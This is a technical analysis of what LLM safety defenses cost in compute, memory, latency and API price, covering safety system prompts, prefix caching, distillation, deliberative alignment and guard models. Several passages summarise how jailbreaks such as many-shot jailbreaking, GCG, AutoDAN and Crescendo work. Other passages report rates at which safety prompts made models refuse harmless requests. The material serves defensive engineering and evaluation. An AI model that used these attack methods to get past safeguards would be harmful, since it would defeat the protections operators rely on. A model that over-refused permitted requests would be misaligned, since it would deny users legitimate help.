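During prefill, each token passes through nearly all of the model's weights, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A model with *P* weights therefore needs about 2*PT* operations to read *T* tokens. Attention adds a second term, because the model also compares each token with every earlier one. In a layer of width *d*, comparing two tokens and combining their values takes about 4*d* operations, and *T* tokens form about *T*²/2 pairs. For a model with *L* layers,

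operations ≈ 2*PT* + 2*LdT*²,

and the prefill time is the number of operations divided by the speed that the chip achieves.

Mistral-7B has 7.24 billion weights and 32 layers of width 4,096. For a prompt of 775 tokens, the first term is 1.12 × 10¹³ operations. The second term, for attention, is 0.016 × 10¹³, or 1.4% as much, so attention hardly matters at this length. But the attention term grows with the square of the prompt length and equals the first term at about 55,000 tokens.

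An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the first term takes at least 36 ms. The table compares this minimum with the measured delays.

| Model | Operations for 775 tokens | Time at peak speed (ms) | Measured increase (ms) | Implied share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.12 × 10¹³ | 36.0 | 46.4 | 78% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.90 × 10¹³ | 60.9 | 71.6 | 85% |
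| Mistral-Small | 3.45 × 10¹³ | 110.5 | 161.1 | 69% |

The estimate roughly matches the study's input times for all three models, which confirms that those times measure prefill and not complete answers. The implied speeds are surprisingly high, though, since programs that run a whole model seldom sustain 80% of a chip's peak.

Nemo's 85% is probably too high because of an error in the token count. The pruning study lists 775 extra tokens for every model, but Nemo's vocabulary is about four times as large as the other two models', so it needs fewer tokens for the same text. In the training-free study, the same prompt added 774 tokens to Mistral-7B's input but only 699 to LLaMA3-8B's, and LLaMA3-8B's vocabulary is nearly as large as Nemo's. If Nemo also needed about 700, the minimum time falls to 55 ms and the implied share of peak speed to 77%.

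### What fixed overhead may hide

Without the safety prompt, Mistral-7B still took 35 ms to process an MT-Bench question. These questions average about 83 tokens, which need only 4 ms of calculation at peak speed. The card also has to fetch all 14.5 GB of weights from its memory once per pass, which takes about 7 ms at 2 TB per second. Most of the 35 ms must therefore come from something other than calculation at peak speed and fetching weights.

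A likely explanation is the time the main processor takes to send each layer's instructions to the graphics card. The input times without the prompt fit this fairly well, at 1.1 ms per layer for Mistral-7B (32 layers) and Nemo (40 layers), and 1.3 ms per layer for Mistral-Small (56 layers).

Subtracting one input time from the other cancels this overhead only if it adds the same amount to both, and it may not, because it can overlap with the calculation. With a short input, the card finishes each instruction quickly and waits for the next. A long input keeps the card busy while the processor sends further instructions, so the overhead adds no time. In that case, the 35 ms baseline is mostly waiting, and subtracting it removes too much.

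The overlap would also explain the high implied speeds. Dividing the operations for the whole input by the time taken to process it gives 49% of peak speed for Mistral-7B, 55% for Nemo (using LLaMA3-8B's token count) and 53% for Mistral-Small. These shares vary less than those in the table and are more typical of a complete model.

The difference matters to a developer who wants to apply the 46 ms figure to another set-up. At 49% of peak speed, 775 tokens take about 73 ms, so the prompt would add roughly that much on a server without the instruction overhead. On the study's own set-up, the first 280 or so extra tokens would add almost nothing, because the card could process them while it would otherwise be idle. The study tested only one prompt length, and measurements at several would settle the question.

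Either figure is small compared with the several seconds a complete answer takes, but the extra work matters more on a busy server. At ten requests per second, processing the prompt would take 46% to 73% of one A100's time. Batching requests wouldn't help much, because the number of operations per token stays the same.

### The prompt's share of the KV cache

How much of the KV cache the prompt takes up depends on the structure of the model's attention. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which are parallel units that each look for different relations between tokens. The size of the cache is

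bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, it needs 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a MiB is 1,024 KiB.)

| Model | Layers | Key-value heads | Cache per token (KiB) | Cache for 775 tokens (MiB) |
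|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 8 | 128 | 97 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 40 | 8 | 160 | 121 |
| Mistral-Small | 56 | 8 | 224 | 170 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 32 | 512 | 388 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80 | 8 | 320 | 242 |

LLaMA2-7B needs four times as much cache per token as Mistral-7B, although the two models are almost the same size. In Mistral-7B, each group of four attention heads shares one set of keys and values, while in LLaMA2-7B every head has its own. LLaMA3-70B also shares keys and values between heads, so it needs less cache per token than LLaMA2-7B despite having ten times as many weights.

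For one user, 97 MiB is negligible, but a server needs another 97 MiB for every request in progress unless it can share one copy through prefix caching. Suppose a 24 GB card holds Mistral-7B in 16 bits and has 8 GB left for the cache, which is enough for about 61,000 tokens. In the training-free study, an average MT-Bench question and its answer came to 394 tokens without the safety prompt and 1,136 with it. The card could handle about 155 such requests at once without the prompt but only 53 with it. The loss is smaller for long conversations. If each conversation takes up 4,000 tokens without the prompt, adding it lowers the number the card can handle at once from 15 to 12.

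A larger cache also slows decoding a little, because the card rereads the cache for each new token. The prompt adds 97 MiB to the cache, which takes about 0.05 ms to read. But with 50 requests in progress, the card reads an extra 5 GB at every step, about a third of what it reads for the weights.

### Why an output token takes longer than an input token

In prefill, the card fetches each weight once and uses it for all 775 tokens. In decoding, it fetches all the weights again for every token, because the model can't start a token until the previous one is finished. On an 80 GB A100, fetching Mistral-7B's 16-bit weights takes about 7 ms. In the pruning study, each prompt token added only 0.06 ms of input time on the same card, so for a single user an output token should take at least a hundred times as long as an input token.

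Measured decoding is slower still. In the training-free study, Mistral-7B took 8.93 seconds to produce an average of 310.9 tokens, or 28.7 ms each. At that rate, two output tokens take longer than the 46 ms that the entire prompt adds. The change in the total time for an answer is roughly

extra time ≈ added prefill time + change in output tokens × time per output token,

and the second term easily outweighs the first. A server that generates answers for many users together fetches the weights once per step for all of them, which makes each output token cheaper for the operator. Each user still has to wait for one step per token.

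### What happened to total answer time

In the training-free study, Si and colleagues tested seven published methods and LLaMA 2's default system prompt on four models: LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights. The smaller models ran on a 40 GB A100 and the largest on an 80 GB one. For each MT-Bench question, they recorded the time from submitting the prompt to receiving the last token of the answer, the number of input and output tokens, and the memory in use just before decoding and at its peak.

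Four of the tested methods change the input. The LLaMA 2 system prompt is a general instruction to be helpful, honest and safe. SAGE has the model judge whether a request is safe before answering it. Intention Analysis has the model describe the user's intention in a first turn and answer in a second. The fourth is the Goal Prioritization prompt. The table gives the average time in seconds, with the average number of output tokens in brackets.

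| Prompt | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.62 (324) | 8.93 (311) | 10.14 (339) | 32.57 (319) |
| LLaMA 2 system prompt | 8.45 (300) | 8.18 (281) | 10.09 (336) | 34.35 (334) |
| SAGE | 9.60 (336) | 7.68 (258) | 11.14 (364) | 34.06 (332) |
| Goal Prioritization | 8.16 (240) | 9.34 (279) | 10.51 (310) | 35.28 (338) |
| Intention Analysis | 7.94 (258) | 7.85 (262) | 11.05 (341) | 34.29 (332) |

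On LLaMA2-7B, the Goal Prioritization prompt added about 810 tokens to the average input, yet the total time per reply fell from 8.62 to 8.16 seconds because the average answer shrank from 323.5 to 240.3 tokens. The longer input added about 1.8 seconds, but writing 83 fewer tokens at 26.6 ms each saved 2.2 seconds.

The same prompt made the other three models slower, by 0.4 seconds on Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B and by 2.7 seconds on LLaMA3-70B. Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B wrote shorter answers, but not short enough to offset the longer input. Of the 16 combinations of prompt and model in the table, only these two had time and answer length move in opposite directions. Answer length therefore predicts the effect on total time better than prompt length does.

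The differences are modest, from 14% faster to 11% slower, and Si and colleagues give no margins of error. The answers also seem to have been limited to 500 tokens, since some other methods in the study averaged exactly 500.0. A limit would hide part of the effect of a prompt that lengthens answers, because adding text at the beginning of an answer that already reaches the limit only cuts off more of the end.

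### What the memory readings reveal

The longer input added 1.8 seconds on LLaMA2-7B, far more than the formula predicts for a 16-bit model. The memory readings help explain why. LLaMA2-7B occupied 25,713 MB before decoding. Its 6.74 billion weights would take 12,853 MiB at 2 bytes each and 25,705 MiB at 4 bytes each, so the model must have run in 32 bits, and the reported figures must be in MiB. The same calculation gives 32 bits for Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. For LLaMA3-70B it gives about one byte per weight, so that model ran in 8 bits.

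The A100's peak speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is 19.5 trillion operations per second, one-sixteenth of its 16-bit peak. At that speed, reading the extra 810 tokens takes at least 0.56 seconds. The remaining 1.2 seconds may come from running below peak speed and from decoding with a longer cache, which some programs copy as well as read at every step. Most developers serve the model in 16 bits, so their prefill would take less time than it did in the study.

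LLaMA2-7B's cache takes 1 MiB per token at 32 bits. The prompt raised the average total of input and output from 409 to 1,136 tokens, so peak memory should have risen by about 727 MiB, and it rose by 724 MiB. For LLaMA3-70B, assuming a 16-bit cache, peak memory should have risen by 224 MiB, and it rose by 243 MiB.

The prediction fails for Mistral-7B, where the cache should have grown by 186 MiB but peak memory rose by 480 MiB. Mistral's cache is small enough that the peak probably came during prefill, when the card also holds temporary results for the whole input. For LLaMA3-8B, the recorded peak was 31,411.0 MiB both with and without the prompt. That peak must have come from something other than the request, perhaps a step in loading the model, and the predicted rise of 168 MiB was too small to exceed it.

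### Prompts that ask for written reasoning

The Goal Prioritization prompt requires the model to write "internal thoughts" and two labels, which total roughly 30 tokens in the prompt's example of a harmless request. Mistral-7B takes 28.7 ms to write each token, so these add almost 0.9 seconds, about 19 times the 46 ms that the prompt adds to the input time. If the operator hides the thoughts, users wait that much longer before they see anything.

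The effect on total response time depends on the request. A refusal is quick even when it includes the thoughts. For an ordinary request, the model writes the thoughts in addition to the answer, so the reply takes longer unless the prompt also shortens the answer. The prompt didn't do this on LLaMA3-70B, and the average output grew by 19 tokens. SAGE, which also asks for a written judgement, lengthened the output on every model except Mistral-7B.

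Written reasoning can also distort the safety scores. In the training-free study, Si and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "harmful", "illegal" and "malicious". An answer containing the words "not harmful" would therefore count as a refusal even if it went on to provide what was requested. This may be why SAGE had a measured refusal rate of 100% on harmless requests with Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, even though its answers to MT-Bench questions on Mistral-7B were rated 9.05 out of 10, higher than those of the unmodified model.

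The format also seems to interfere with multiple-choice tests. With the Goal Prioritization prompt, LLaMA3-70B's score on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 22.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Si and colleagues suggest that the added text disrupts the model's understanding of the task. But the same model's score for open-ended answers rose from 8.95 to 9.30, so the more likely cause is that the test requires an immediate answer, while the prompt has the model write its thoughts first.

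Even for open-ended answers, the evidence on quality is inconsistent. On Mistral-7B, the prompt raised the MT-Bench score from 8.18 to 8.93 in the training-free study but lowered it from 8.07 to 7.33 in the pruning study. Both studies used the same model version, questions and grading model.

A shorter prompt can provide some of the protection. The LLaMA 2 system prompt adds 115 tokens to Mistral-7B's input, about a seventh as many as Goal Prioritization, and contains no instruction to write out reasoning. With it, the model refused 90% of harmful HarmBench requests, up from 67.5% without it, compared with 99% under Goal Prioritization. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 9% to 23% with the LLaMA 2 prompt and to 38% with Goal Prioritization.

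The short LLaMA 2 prompt protects less well against attacks than the longer Goal Prioritization prompt. GCG, an automated method that appends a string of odd characters to a request, succeeded 78% of the time against the unmodified model and 10% with the LLaMA 2 prompt. The success rate of AutoDAN, which writes fluent jailbreaks, fell only from 76% to 61%. With Goal Prioritization, both attacks succeeded 1% of the time or less. On LLaMA2-7B, the model it was written for, the short prompt raised refusals of harmless requests from 40% to 91%, more than the long prompt did.

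### How long deployed system prompts are

The Goal Prioritization prompt is 775 tokens long, or about 580 words. Commercial products often put much more text in front of each request. For the largest recent count, *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, from 62 companies.

| Type of product | Prompts | Mean length (words) |
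|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 155 | 5,630 |
| Coding agent | 108 | 3,878 |
| Autonomous agent | 22 | 4,590 |
| App builder | 18 | 7,153 |
| Narrow or embedded assistant | 99 | 1,368 |
| Search or research assistant | 5 | 989 |

Prompt lengths vary widely within each type. For chat assistants, the standard deviation is 7,114 words, larger than the mean. Outsiders extracted or reconstructed all but 31 of the prompts, so those versions may be incomplete or inaccurate.

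Only a small part of this text concerns safety. Patsakis and colleagues used a simple program to sort the paragraphs by purpose and found that 58% of the words describe tools and procedures, while 5.4% set out safety policy. Across all 407 prompts, safety policy averages about 220 words, or some 290 tokens, per prompt. The program isn't very reliable. In a check of 48 paragraphs, it sorted 73% correctly, and for safety policy it was right on four of six.

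The prompts that companies publish can be much shorter than the ones they use. For five Claude models, Patsakis and colleagues compared the prompt that Anthropic publishes with a leaked version. The published prompts average 3,080 words, about a third of which concern safety, while the leaked ones average 20,215 words, of which 8.9% do. Most of the extra text is instructions for tools. Simon Willison, a software developer, asked Claude about an instruction missing from the published prompt and got the reply that the published text is followed by further blocks for whichever features are switched on. A model's description of its own input is weak evidence, but here it agrees with the comparison.

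Other counts are in the same range. *Claude's System Prompt* (Breunig, 2025) counts 16,739 words for Claude, including tool definitions, and 2,218 for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT. For coding agents, *Arbiter* (2026) gives 78,000 characters for Anthropic's Claude Code, 27,000 for Google's Gemini CLI with every optional section switched on, and 22,000 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. At about four characters per token, these are roughly 19,500, 6,750 and 5,500 tokens.

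The published system prompt for Anthropic's Opus models also grew, though not steadily, from about 350 words in July 2024 to about 3,200 in July 2026, according to Copes in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*.

A prompt of 20,215 words is about 27,000 tokens. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but the formula can be applied to the same prompt on Mistral-7B. The first term comes to 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations, and attention, which was negligible at 775 tokens, adds 1.9 × 10¹⁴. At half of an A100's peak speed, prefill would take 3.7 seconds. Each separate copy of the cache would take 3.5 GB, so the 24 GB card in the earlier example could serve only two users at once.

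The safety policy in such a prompt, about 1,800 words or 2,400 tokens, would account for 0.4 seconds of the prefill time. The same text would take a little over 0.2 seconds on its own. It takes longer inside the full prompt because the model also compares it with the other 24,600 tokens.

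## How much of the prompt's cost can be removed?

A server that puts the Goal Prioritization prompt in front of every request computes the same keys and values for the prompt's 775 tokens each time. Prefix caching stores the keys and values after the first request and reuses them, which removes nearly all of the added prefill time. The prompt still takes up memory and context, and the model still generates the internal thoughts it requires. To remove this overhead as well, a developer has to shorten the prompt or train the model to work without it.

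### How prefix caching works

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two requests that open with the same 775 tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens. If one token differs, the keys and values after it differ too, so a match has to be exact and start at the first token.

When the carpet question arrives, the server converts the whole input to tokens and compares it with stored sequences, starting from the beginning. The longest match is the safety prompt, so the server reuses the prompt's stored keys and values and runs prefill on only the remaining dozen or so tokens. It then stores the new keys and values in case a later message continues the conversation.

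Dexter, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Query Scheduling with Prefix Reuse and Latency Constraints*, describe a common way to organise the store. It is a tree in which requests with the same opening share a branch and split where their texts diverge. When the memory fills up, the server deletes whatever has gone unused for longest. For an input of *n* tokens, of which *m* match, they model the remaining prefill work as

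(1 + *cn*)(*n* − *m*),

where *c* is the relative cost of attention. The carpet question and the safety prompt come to about 787 tokens, of which 775 match, so roughly 1.5% of the prefill work remains.

On a service with several graphics cards, the match helps only if the request reaches a card that holds the stored values. Sending every request with the same opening to one card overloads it, while spreading requests evenly makes each card repeat the work. *Preble* (Srivatsa, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that balances the two. It sends a request to the card with the longest match if the matched part is longer than the rest of the request. Otherwise it picks the card with the least work, counting the time needed to recompute anything the card would have to delete. If an opening becomes too popular for one card, the scheduler copies it to others. In their tests, average latency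 was 1.5 to 14.5 times lower than with SGLang, a widely used serving program. The workloads suited caching, since 85% to 97% of the tokens in a prompt also appeared in other requests.

Routing matters less when all of a server's users share the same safety prompt. Each GPU computes the prompt once, in 46 to 73 ms for Mistral-7B on an A100, and stores its own 97 MiB copy of the result. Steady traffic then keeps that copy from being deleted.

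### What caching leaves behind

Even with caching, the GPU has to reread the prompt's keys and values for every output token. For Mistral-7B, these take up 97 MiB, which an A100 serving one user reads in about 0.05 ms, or 15 ms over a 300-token answer. Caching removes the 46 to 73 ms the user would otherwise wait for prefill, leaving only those 15 ms, spread over an answer that took more than eight seconds in the training-free study.

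Measurements on an Intel laptop show the same pattern. OpenVINO's *Long context optimizations for LLM models* reports that caching a 1,000-token input on the built-in graphics processor cut the time to first token from 943 to 175 ms, but the time per output token only from 30.5 to 28.9 ms.

Caching can also recover most of the memory if requests share one stored copy of the prompt. In the earlier example, a 24 GB card could handle about 155 requests at once without the prompt and 53 with it. Sharing one copy would raise the 53 to about 166, which is slightly more than without the prompt because the answers were shorter with it.

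Even when requests share one copy of the prompt, the server may still reread it for each of them. With 166 requests in progress, a simple attention program reads the prompt's 97 MiB once per request, or about 17 GB per step, which is more than the server reads for the weights. Some serving programs read the shared part once for the whole batch. The prompt also takes up the same amount of context whether or not the server caches it. Its 775 tokens fill 9.5% of an 8,192-token window.

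The largest remaining delay comes from generating the output. Mistral-7B takes almost 0.9 seconds to write the roughly 30 tokens of labels and internal thoughts, and caching does not reduce that time.

### What providers charge

Companies that sell access to their models charge much less for input they can read from a cache. The table gives standard prices in dollars per million tokens as of early December 2026, from Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google's published price list.

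| Model | Uncached input | Writing to the cache | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | – | 0.075 |

The write prices include storage for at least 5 minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. Google charges separately for storage, at $0.50 per million tokens per hour, and will double its prices for this model on January 1, 2027.

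At Fable 5.2's prices, sending 775 tokens with each of a million requests costs $6,200 uncached. If nearly every request finds the cache, it costs about $155. Output costs $40 per million tokens, so 30 tokens of internal thoughts come to $1,200, almost eight times as much as the cached prompt that asks for them. (These sums assume the same token counts as for Mistral-7B, although each company splits text into tokens in its own way.)

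Whether the prompt qualifies for the discount depends on its length. Anthropic's current models cache openings of at least 512 tokens, but the minimum for GPT-5.6 and later OpenAI models is 1,024. The Goal Prioritization prompt falls short of that unless the operator has other fixed instructions to send with it. In its caching guide, OpenAI suggests that operators consider lengthening such prompts with useful material, and gives a formula for when this saves money. If *M* is the minimum length, *r* and *w* are the prices of reading and writing relative to uncached input, and *N* is the number of requests, lengthening a prompt of *L* tokens to the minimum pays when

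*L* > *M*(*r* + (*w* − *r*)/*N*).

For GPT-6.2 Astra, *r* is 0.05 and *w* is 1.25, so the threshold is about 51 + 1,229/*N* tokens. A 775-token prompt exceeds this from the second request onward. Over a million requests, the lengthened prompt would cost about $410 in cache reads, compared with $6,200 for the original.

For the same reason, shortening a prompt can make it more expensive. If an operator of Fable 5.2 cut the 775-token prompt to 390 tokens and sent nothing else in front of the request, the prompt would be too short to cache and would cost $3,120 per million requests, 20 times as much as before. Even the 115-token LLaMA 2 system prompt would cost $920. Most of the commercial system prompts described earlier are thousands of words long, so they would stay above the caching minimum if the operator trimmed a few hundred tokens.

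OpenAI charges the lower cached rate for as long as the storage period lasts, but doesn't promise that the server will reuse the stored values or that latency will fall.

### Requests that miss the cache

An operator can lose the benefit of caching through small details in how a request is written. If the opening contains the current time or the user's name, nothing after that point matches the cached text. Tool definitions come before the system instructions in requests to Claude, so rewording one tool's description forces the server to process the safety prompt again. Anthropic also describes the common mistake of marking the end of the cached text after a part that changes with every request. The operator then pays the cache-writing price each time and never gets a match, which costs 25% more than not caching the text at all.

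The saving also depends on when requests arrive. Anthropic restarts the five-minute storage period at no charge each time the prompt is used, but a service that receives a request every ten minutes would pay the write price every time. It can instead buy an hour's storage, which costs $16 per million tokens on Fable 5.2. Simultaneous requests can also miss the stored prompt, because it becomes available only once the first response has started. To avoid this, the operator can send the prompt in advance with a request for zero output tokens.

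OpenAI keeps stored values on individual machines, so when traffic exceeds about 15 requests per minute, some requests may go to a machine that doesn't have them.

Careful engineering avoids most of these misses. It can't help with safety text that has to come after the user's request.

### When the safety text has to come last

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real harmful question. The model tends to continue the pattern and answer it. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SafeEnd, a defense that appends one fixed exchange after the user's request. In it, a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant refuses in one line. The exchange is roughly 30 tokens long, including the markers that separate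 the speakers.

The researchers tried the same exchange in three positions on Llama-3.1-8B, using harmful requests from HarmBench. They also tested Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Position of the safety example | Many-shot attack (%) | Crescendo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 63.5 | 77.0 |
| Start | 58.0 | 71.5 |
| Middle | 42.5 | 55.8 |
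| End | 4.2 | 0.0 |

The example works very well at the end of the prompt, but there it follows a request that is different every time, so the server has to process it afresh. A server could cache the example if it came at the start, but it is nearly useless there.

Chen and colleagues argue that harmful examples act like a small amount of harmful fine-tuning. In their account, these examples shift the model's internal representation of the request, and the safety example shifts it back. This can't be literally true of a safety example at the end of the prompt, because later tokens in these models don't affect the representations of earlier ones. A safety example there can only influence the answer that follows it.

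Their latency comparison also used Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 harmful examples in the prompt:

| Defense | What it does | Training (hours) | Added time per request (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA | Fine-tunes with reinforcement learning | 5.5 | – |
| MUSE | Fine-tunes with DPO | 4.2 | – |
| SafeEnd | Appends one safety example | – | 0.05 |
| In-context defense | Inserts ten safety examples | – | 0.3 |
| Perplexity filter | Runs an extra pass to measure how unusual the text is | – | 0.9 |
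| Goal Prioritization | Generates and ranks five answers | – | 7.5 |

The 775-token prompt can't account for the 7.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't generate or rank five answers, and Chen and colleagues cite a different paper for it, on teaching models which instructions to prioritize. The 0.05 seconds for SafeEnd is also more than the calculation requires. An A100 at peak speed could process 30 extra tokens in about 1.5 ms, so most of the measured time is probably overhead or variation between runs.

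The example is so short that losing the cache adds little cost. At Fable 5.2's uncached price, its 30 tokens cost $240 per million requests, compared with $155 for the 775-token prompt read from the cache. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's models place an operator's top-level instructions at the end, after the conversation. OpenAI bills those instructions at the uncached rate every time, which is inexpensive for one example but not for a long policy.

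In longer conversations, if the operator moves the example to the end at each turn, the server has to process the model's previous answer again because the text before it no longer matches the cache. For a 300-token answer on Mistral-7B, this takes 18 to 28 ms. Leaving the old examples in place avoids the reprocessing but adds another 30 tokens to the context with every turn.

SafeEnd caused few side effects in the tests. It raised refusals of harmless requests that look suspicious from 9.0% to 9.2%, whereas MUSE raised them to 28.0% and still let through 25.0% of many-shot attacks. However, the attacks weren't designed to defeat SafeEnd, and someone who knew of the fixed example could tell the model to ignore the last exchange. The paper also gives the undefended model's 63.5% figure for 32 harmful examples in one place and for 64 in another.

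### Prompt compression and soft prompts

The simplest way to shorten a prompt is to edit it. In the Goal Prioritization prompt, the long example about good grades is an obvious candidate for cutting, but Si and colleagues tested only the full version. In one common approach to automatic prompt compression, a small language model estimates how predictable each token is from the text before it, and a program deletes the most predictable ones. The main model needs no training, and the operator can compress a fixed prompt once and reuse the result. Cutting 775 tokens in half would save 23 to 37 ms of uncached prefill on Mistral-7B.

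A shorter prompt may work on plain requests but fail under attack, as the LLaMA 2 system prompt did against AutoDAN. That prompt differs from Goal Prioritization in content as well as length, so its length may not be why it failed. Still, a developer who compresses a safety prompt should repeat both the jailbreak tests and the tests on plain requests.

A soft prompt replaces the prompt's text with a few learned vectors. The model normally converts each input token into a vector, which for Mistral-7B has 4,096 numbers. A developer can put extra vectors, which don't have to correspond to any words, in front of the user's tokens and train only those. Twenty of them would contain 81,920 trainable numbers and take up 20 positions in the context, 97% fewer than the 775-token prompt. Training still needs the whole model's activations, for the same reason that LoRA does.

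*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) replaces a guard model with soft prompts, which are vectors trained so that the main model alone gives the same answers as the main model and guard together. The guard classifies the training requests as safe or unsafe, so nobody has to label them. After training, the developer can discard the guard and run only the main model.

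The soft prompt is trained to minimize the total variation distance between the model using it and the guarded system, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to any event. The method also worked with the more common Kullback–Leibler distance. If the total variation distance for a request is 0.03 and the guarded system gives an unsafe answer 1% of the time, the model with the soft prompt does so at most 4% of the time. This guarantee is useful when the two systems are known to be close on a request. Training makes them close on the training requests, but a new kind of jailbreak may be very different from those.

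Soft prompts need access to the model's input vectors, so customers who can only send text through an API can't use them.

### Context distillation

Context distillation removes the prompt entirely. The teacher is the model with the safety prompt, and the student is the same model without it. For each training request, a program compares the probabilities the two give to every next token and adjusts the student's to be closer to the teacher's. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answers used for the comparison, so it learns from the kinds of text it produces.

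Once trained, the student needs none of the 775 tokens. If the developer trains it only on final answers, it can also skip the internal thoughts. With LoRA, the teacher and student can share one set of weights in memory, as the two models in DPO can.

A student model can't be expected to learn protection that its prompted teacher lacks. On four models, *SafeSteer* (2026) compares a teacher that follows a safety system prompt with a steered teacher, whose internal signals are pushed towards refusal during training. Attacks on the steered teacher's students almost never succeeded, on average across seven safety benchmarks. The prompted teacher's students were less safe on all four models, which the paper attributes to that teacher's less consistent refusals.

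When SafeSteer's training covered the whole vocabulary instead of only tokens related to safety, the student models became noticeably worse at mathematics and programming.

The teacher's prompt is only needed during training, so a developer can try many different prompts. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a language model to draft one-paragraph safety prompts for models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights, then compares how often each prompt turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. The prompt's length hardly matters, because the trained model answers users without it.

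Some work on distilling safety prompts concerns classifying harmful text rather than refusing harmful requests. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the safety prompt instructs the model to judge whether a statement breaks safety standards and explain why, using collections of hateful and inoffensive text. A student can become good at labelling such text and still answer a harmful request, so success on this task wouldn't show that distillation preserves refusals.

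### Deliberative alignment

Context distillation teaches a model to act as if it had read the safety text. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 for its reasoning models, also teaches it to recall and apply the text. Developers give a model the relevant part of the safety policy with each training request, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it answers. A second model that can see the policy scores the results. The developers then remove the policy from the input and fine-tune the model on the best examples, so it learns to produce the reasoning from memory. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning, again using the second model to score the answers.

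This takes much more training than the other methods, and it requires a capable judge and the RLHF-style memory described earlier, but a policy of any length adds no input tokens. OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from learning the policy.

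Deliberative alignment may not save time or money compared with a cached prompt, because the model has to write out its reasoning. At Fable 5.2's prices, four output tokens cost about as much as reading 775 tokens from the cache. Mistral-7B would take nearly three seconds to write a hundred tokens of reasoning about the policy. If the model would have reasoned at length about the request anyway, considering the policy may add little. For short everyday questions, the added reasoning could easily cost more than the whole prompt.

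### The case for keeping the text

The main objection to training the prompt into the model is that trained behaviour takes much longer to change than text. An operator who discovers a new jailbreak can add a sentence to the prompt and have it in use within minutes. Storing the new version of a 775-token prompt on Fable 5.2 costs less than one cent. To make the same change in the weights, a developer needs new training examples, another training run and another round of safety tests. The training runs alone took 5.5 hours for MTSA and 4.2 hours for MUSE.

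Many operators can't change a model's weights. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, so a company that starts building on its models today has to put its safety rules in the prompt or in separate checks.

The objection is strong for rules that change often, but weaker for a general policy of refusing to help with weapons, which may stay the same for years. If the developer trained the policy in with LoRA and kept the added matrices separate, withdrawing a bad change is also quick, although making a new one isn't. A developer with access to the weights can train in the stable rules and keep recent ones in a short prompt. Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned version of Goal Prioritization already keeps a short instruction in the prompt, where recent rules could be added.

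## What do checkers, repeated passes and activation changes cost?

An operator can also add computation to each request without changing the model's weights or prompt. A second model can check the request and the answer, the same model can run several times, or the server can alter the model's internal activations while it writes. These methods add anywhere from almost no time to about five times the normal response time.

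### Guard models

To check the carpet question with a guard model, the server combines a safety policy, the question and, if it is ready, the answer into one text. The guard processes this text in one forward pass and outputs a label, often a single word such as "safe". Nearly all of the work is therefore prefill, which takes far less time per token than decoding.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, found that Llama Guard added 722 input tokens per ordinary request with Llama-3.1-8B as the main model. The original Llama Guard has about seven billion weights, so by the prefill formula the check takes about 10 trillion operations, or 0.13 seconds at half the peak speed of the A6000 cards in the test. The average reply took 12.48 seconds without the guard and 12.41 seconds with it, so the check's time was too small to distinguish from the normal variation between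 runs.

Llama Guard adds about 1% to the time a reply takes, but it is listed among the most expensive defenses because the paper also counts tokens. If a provider charged for the guard's input at the main model's rate, and output cost five times as much as input, the check would add 28% to the price of a reply. Guards usually run on cheaper models, which would reduce this increase.

Memory is often the larger obstacle. Seven billion weights take up about 13.5 GB at 16 bits, so this guard and Mistral-7B don't fit together on a 24 GB card. Some guards are small enough for a phone. In a service with many cards, several copies of the main model can share one guard, because it finishes its checks quickly enough to serve them all. The policy text is the same in every check, so the server can also cache it and process only the conversation.

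### Checking beside the answer or before it

A server can run the guard model and the main model on a request at the same time, holding back the first tokens until the guard has finished. If the guard takes 130 ms and prefill takes 35 ms, the user waits about 95 ms longer than without the check. If the guard blocks the request, which happens rarely, the server discards the tokens it has generated.

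To check a complete answer, the server has to hold all of it back until the check is done. In the training-free study, Mistral-7B took an average of 8.93 seconds to write an answer. With such a check, the user would see nothing for about nine seconds, even though the guard adds only a fraction of a second to the total.

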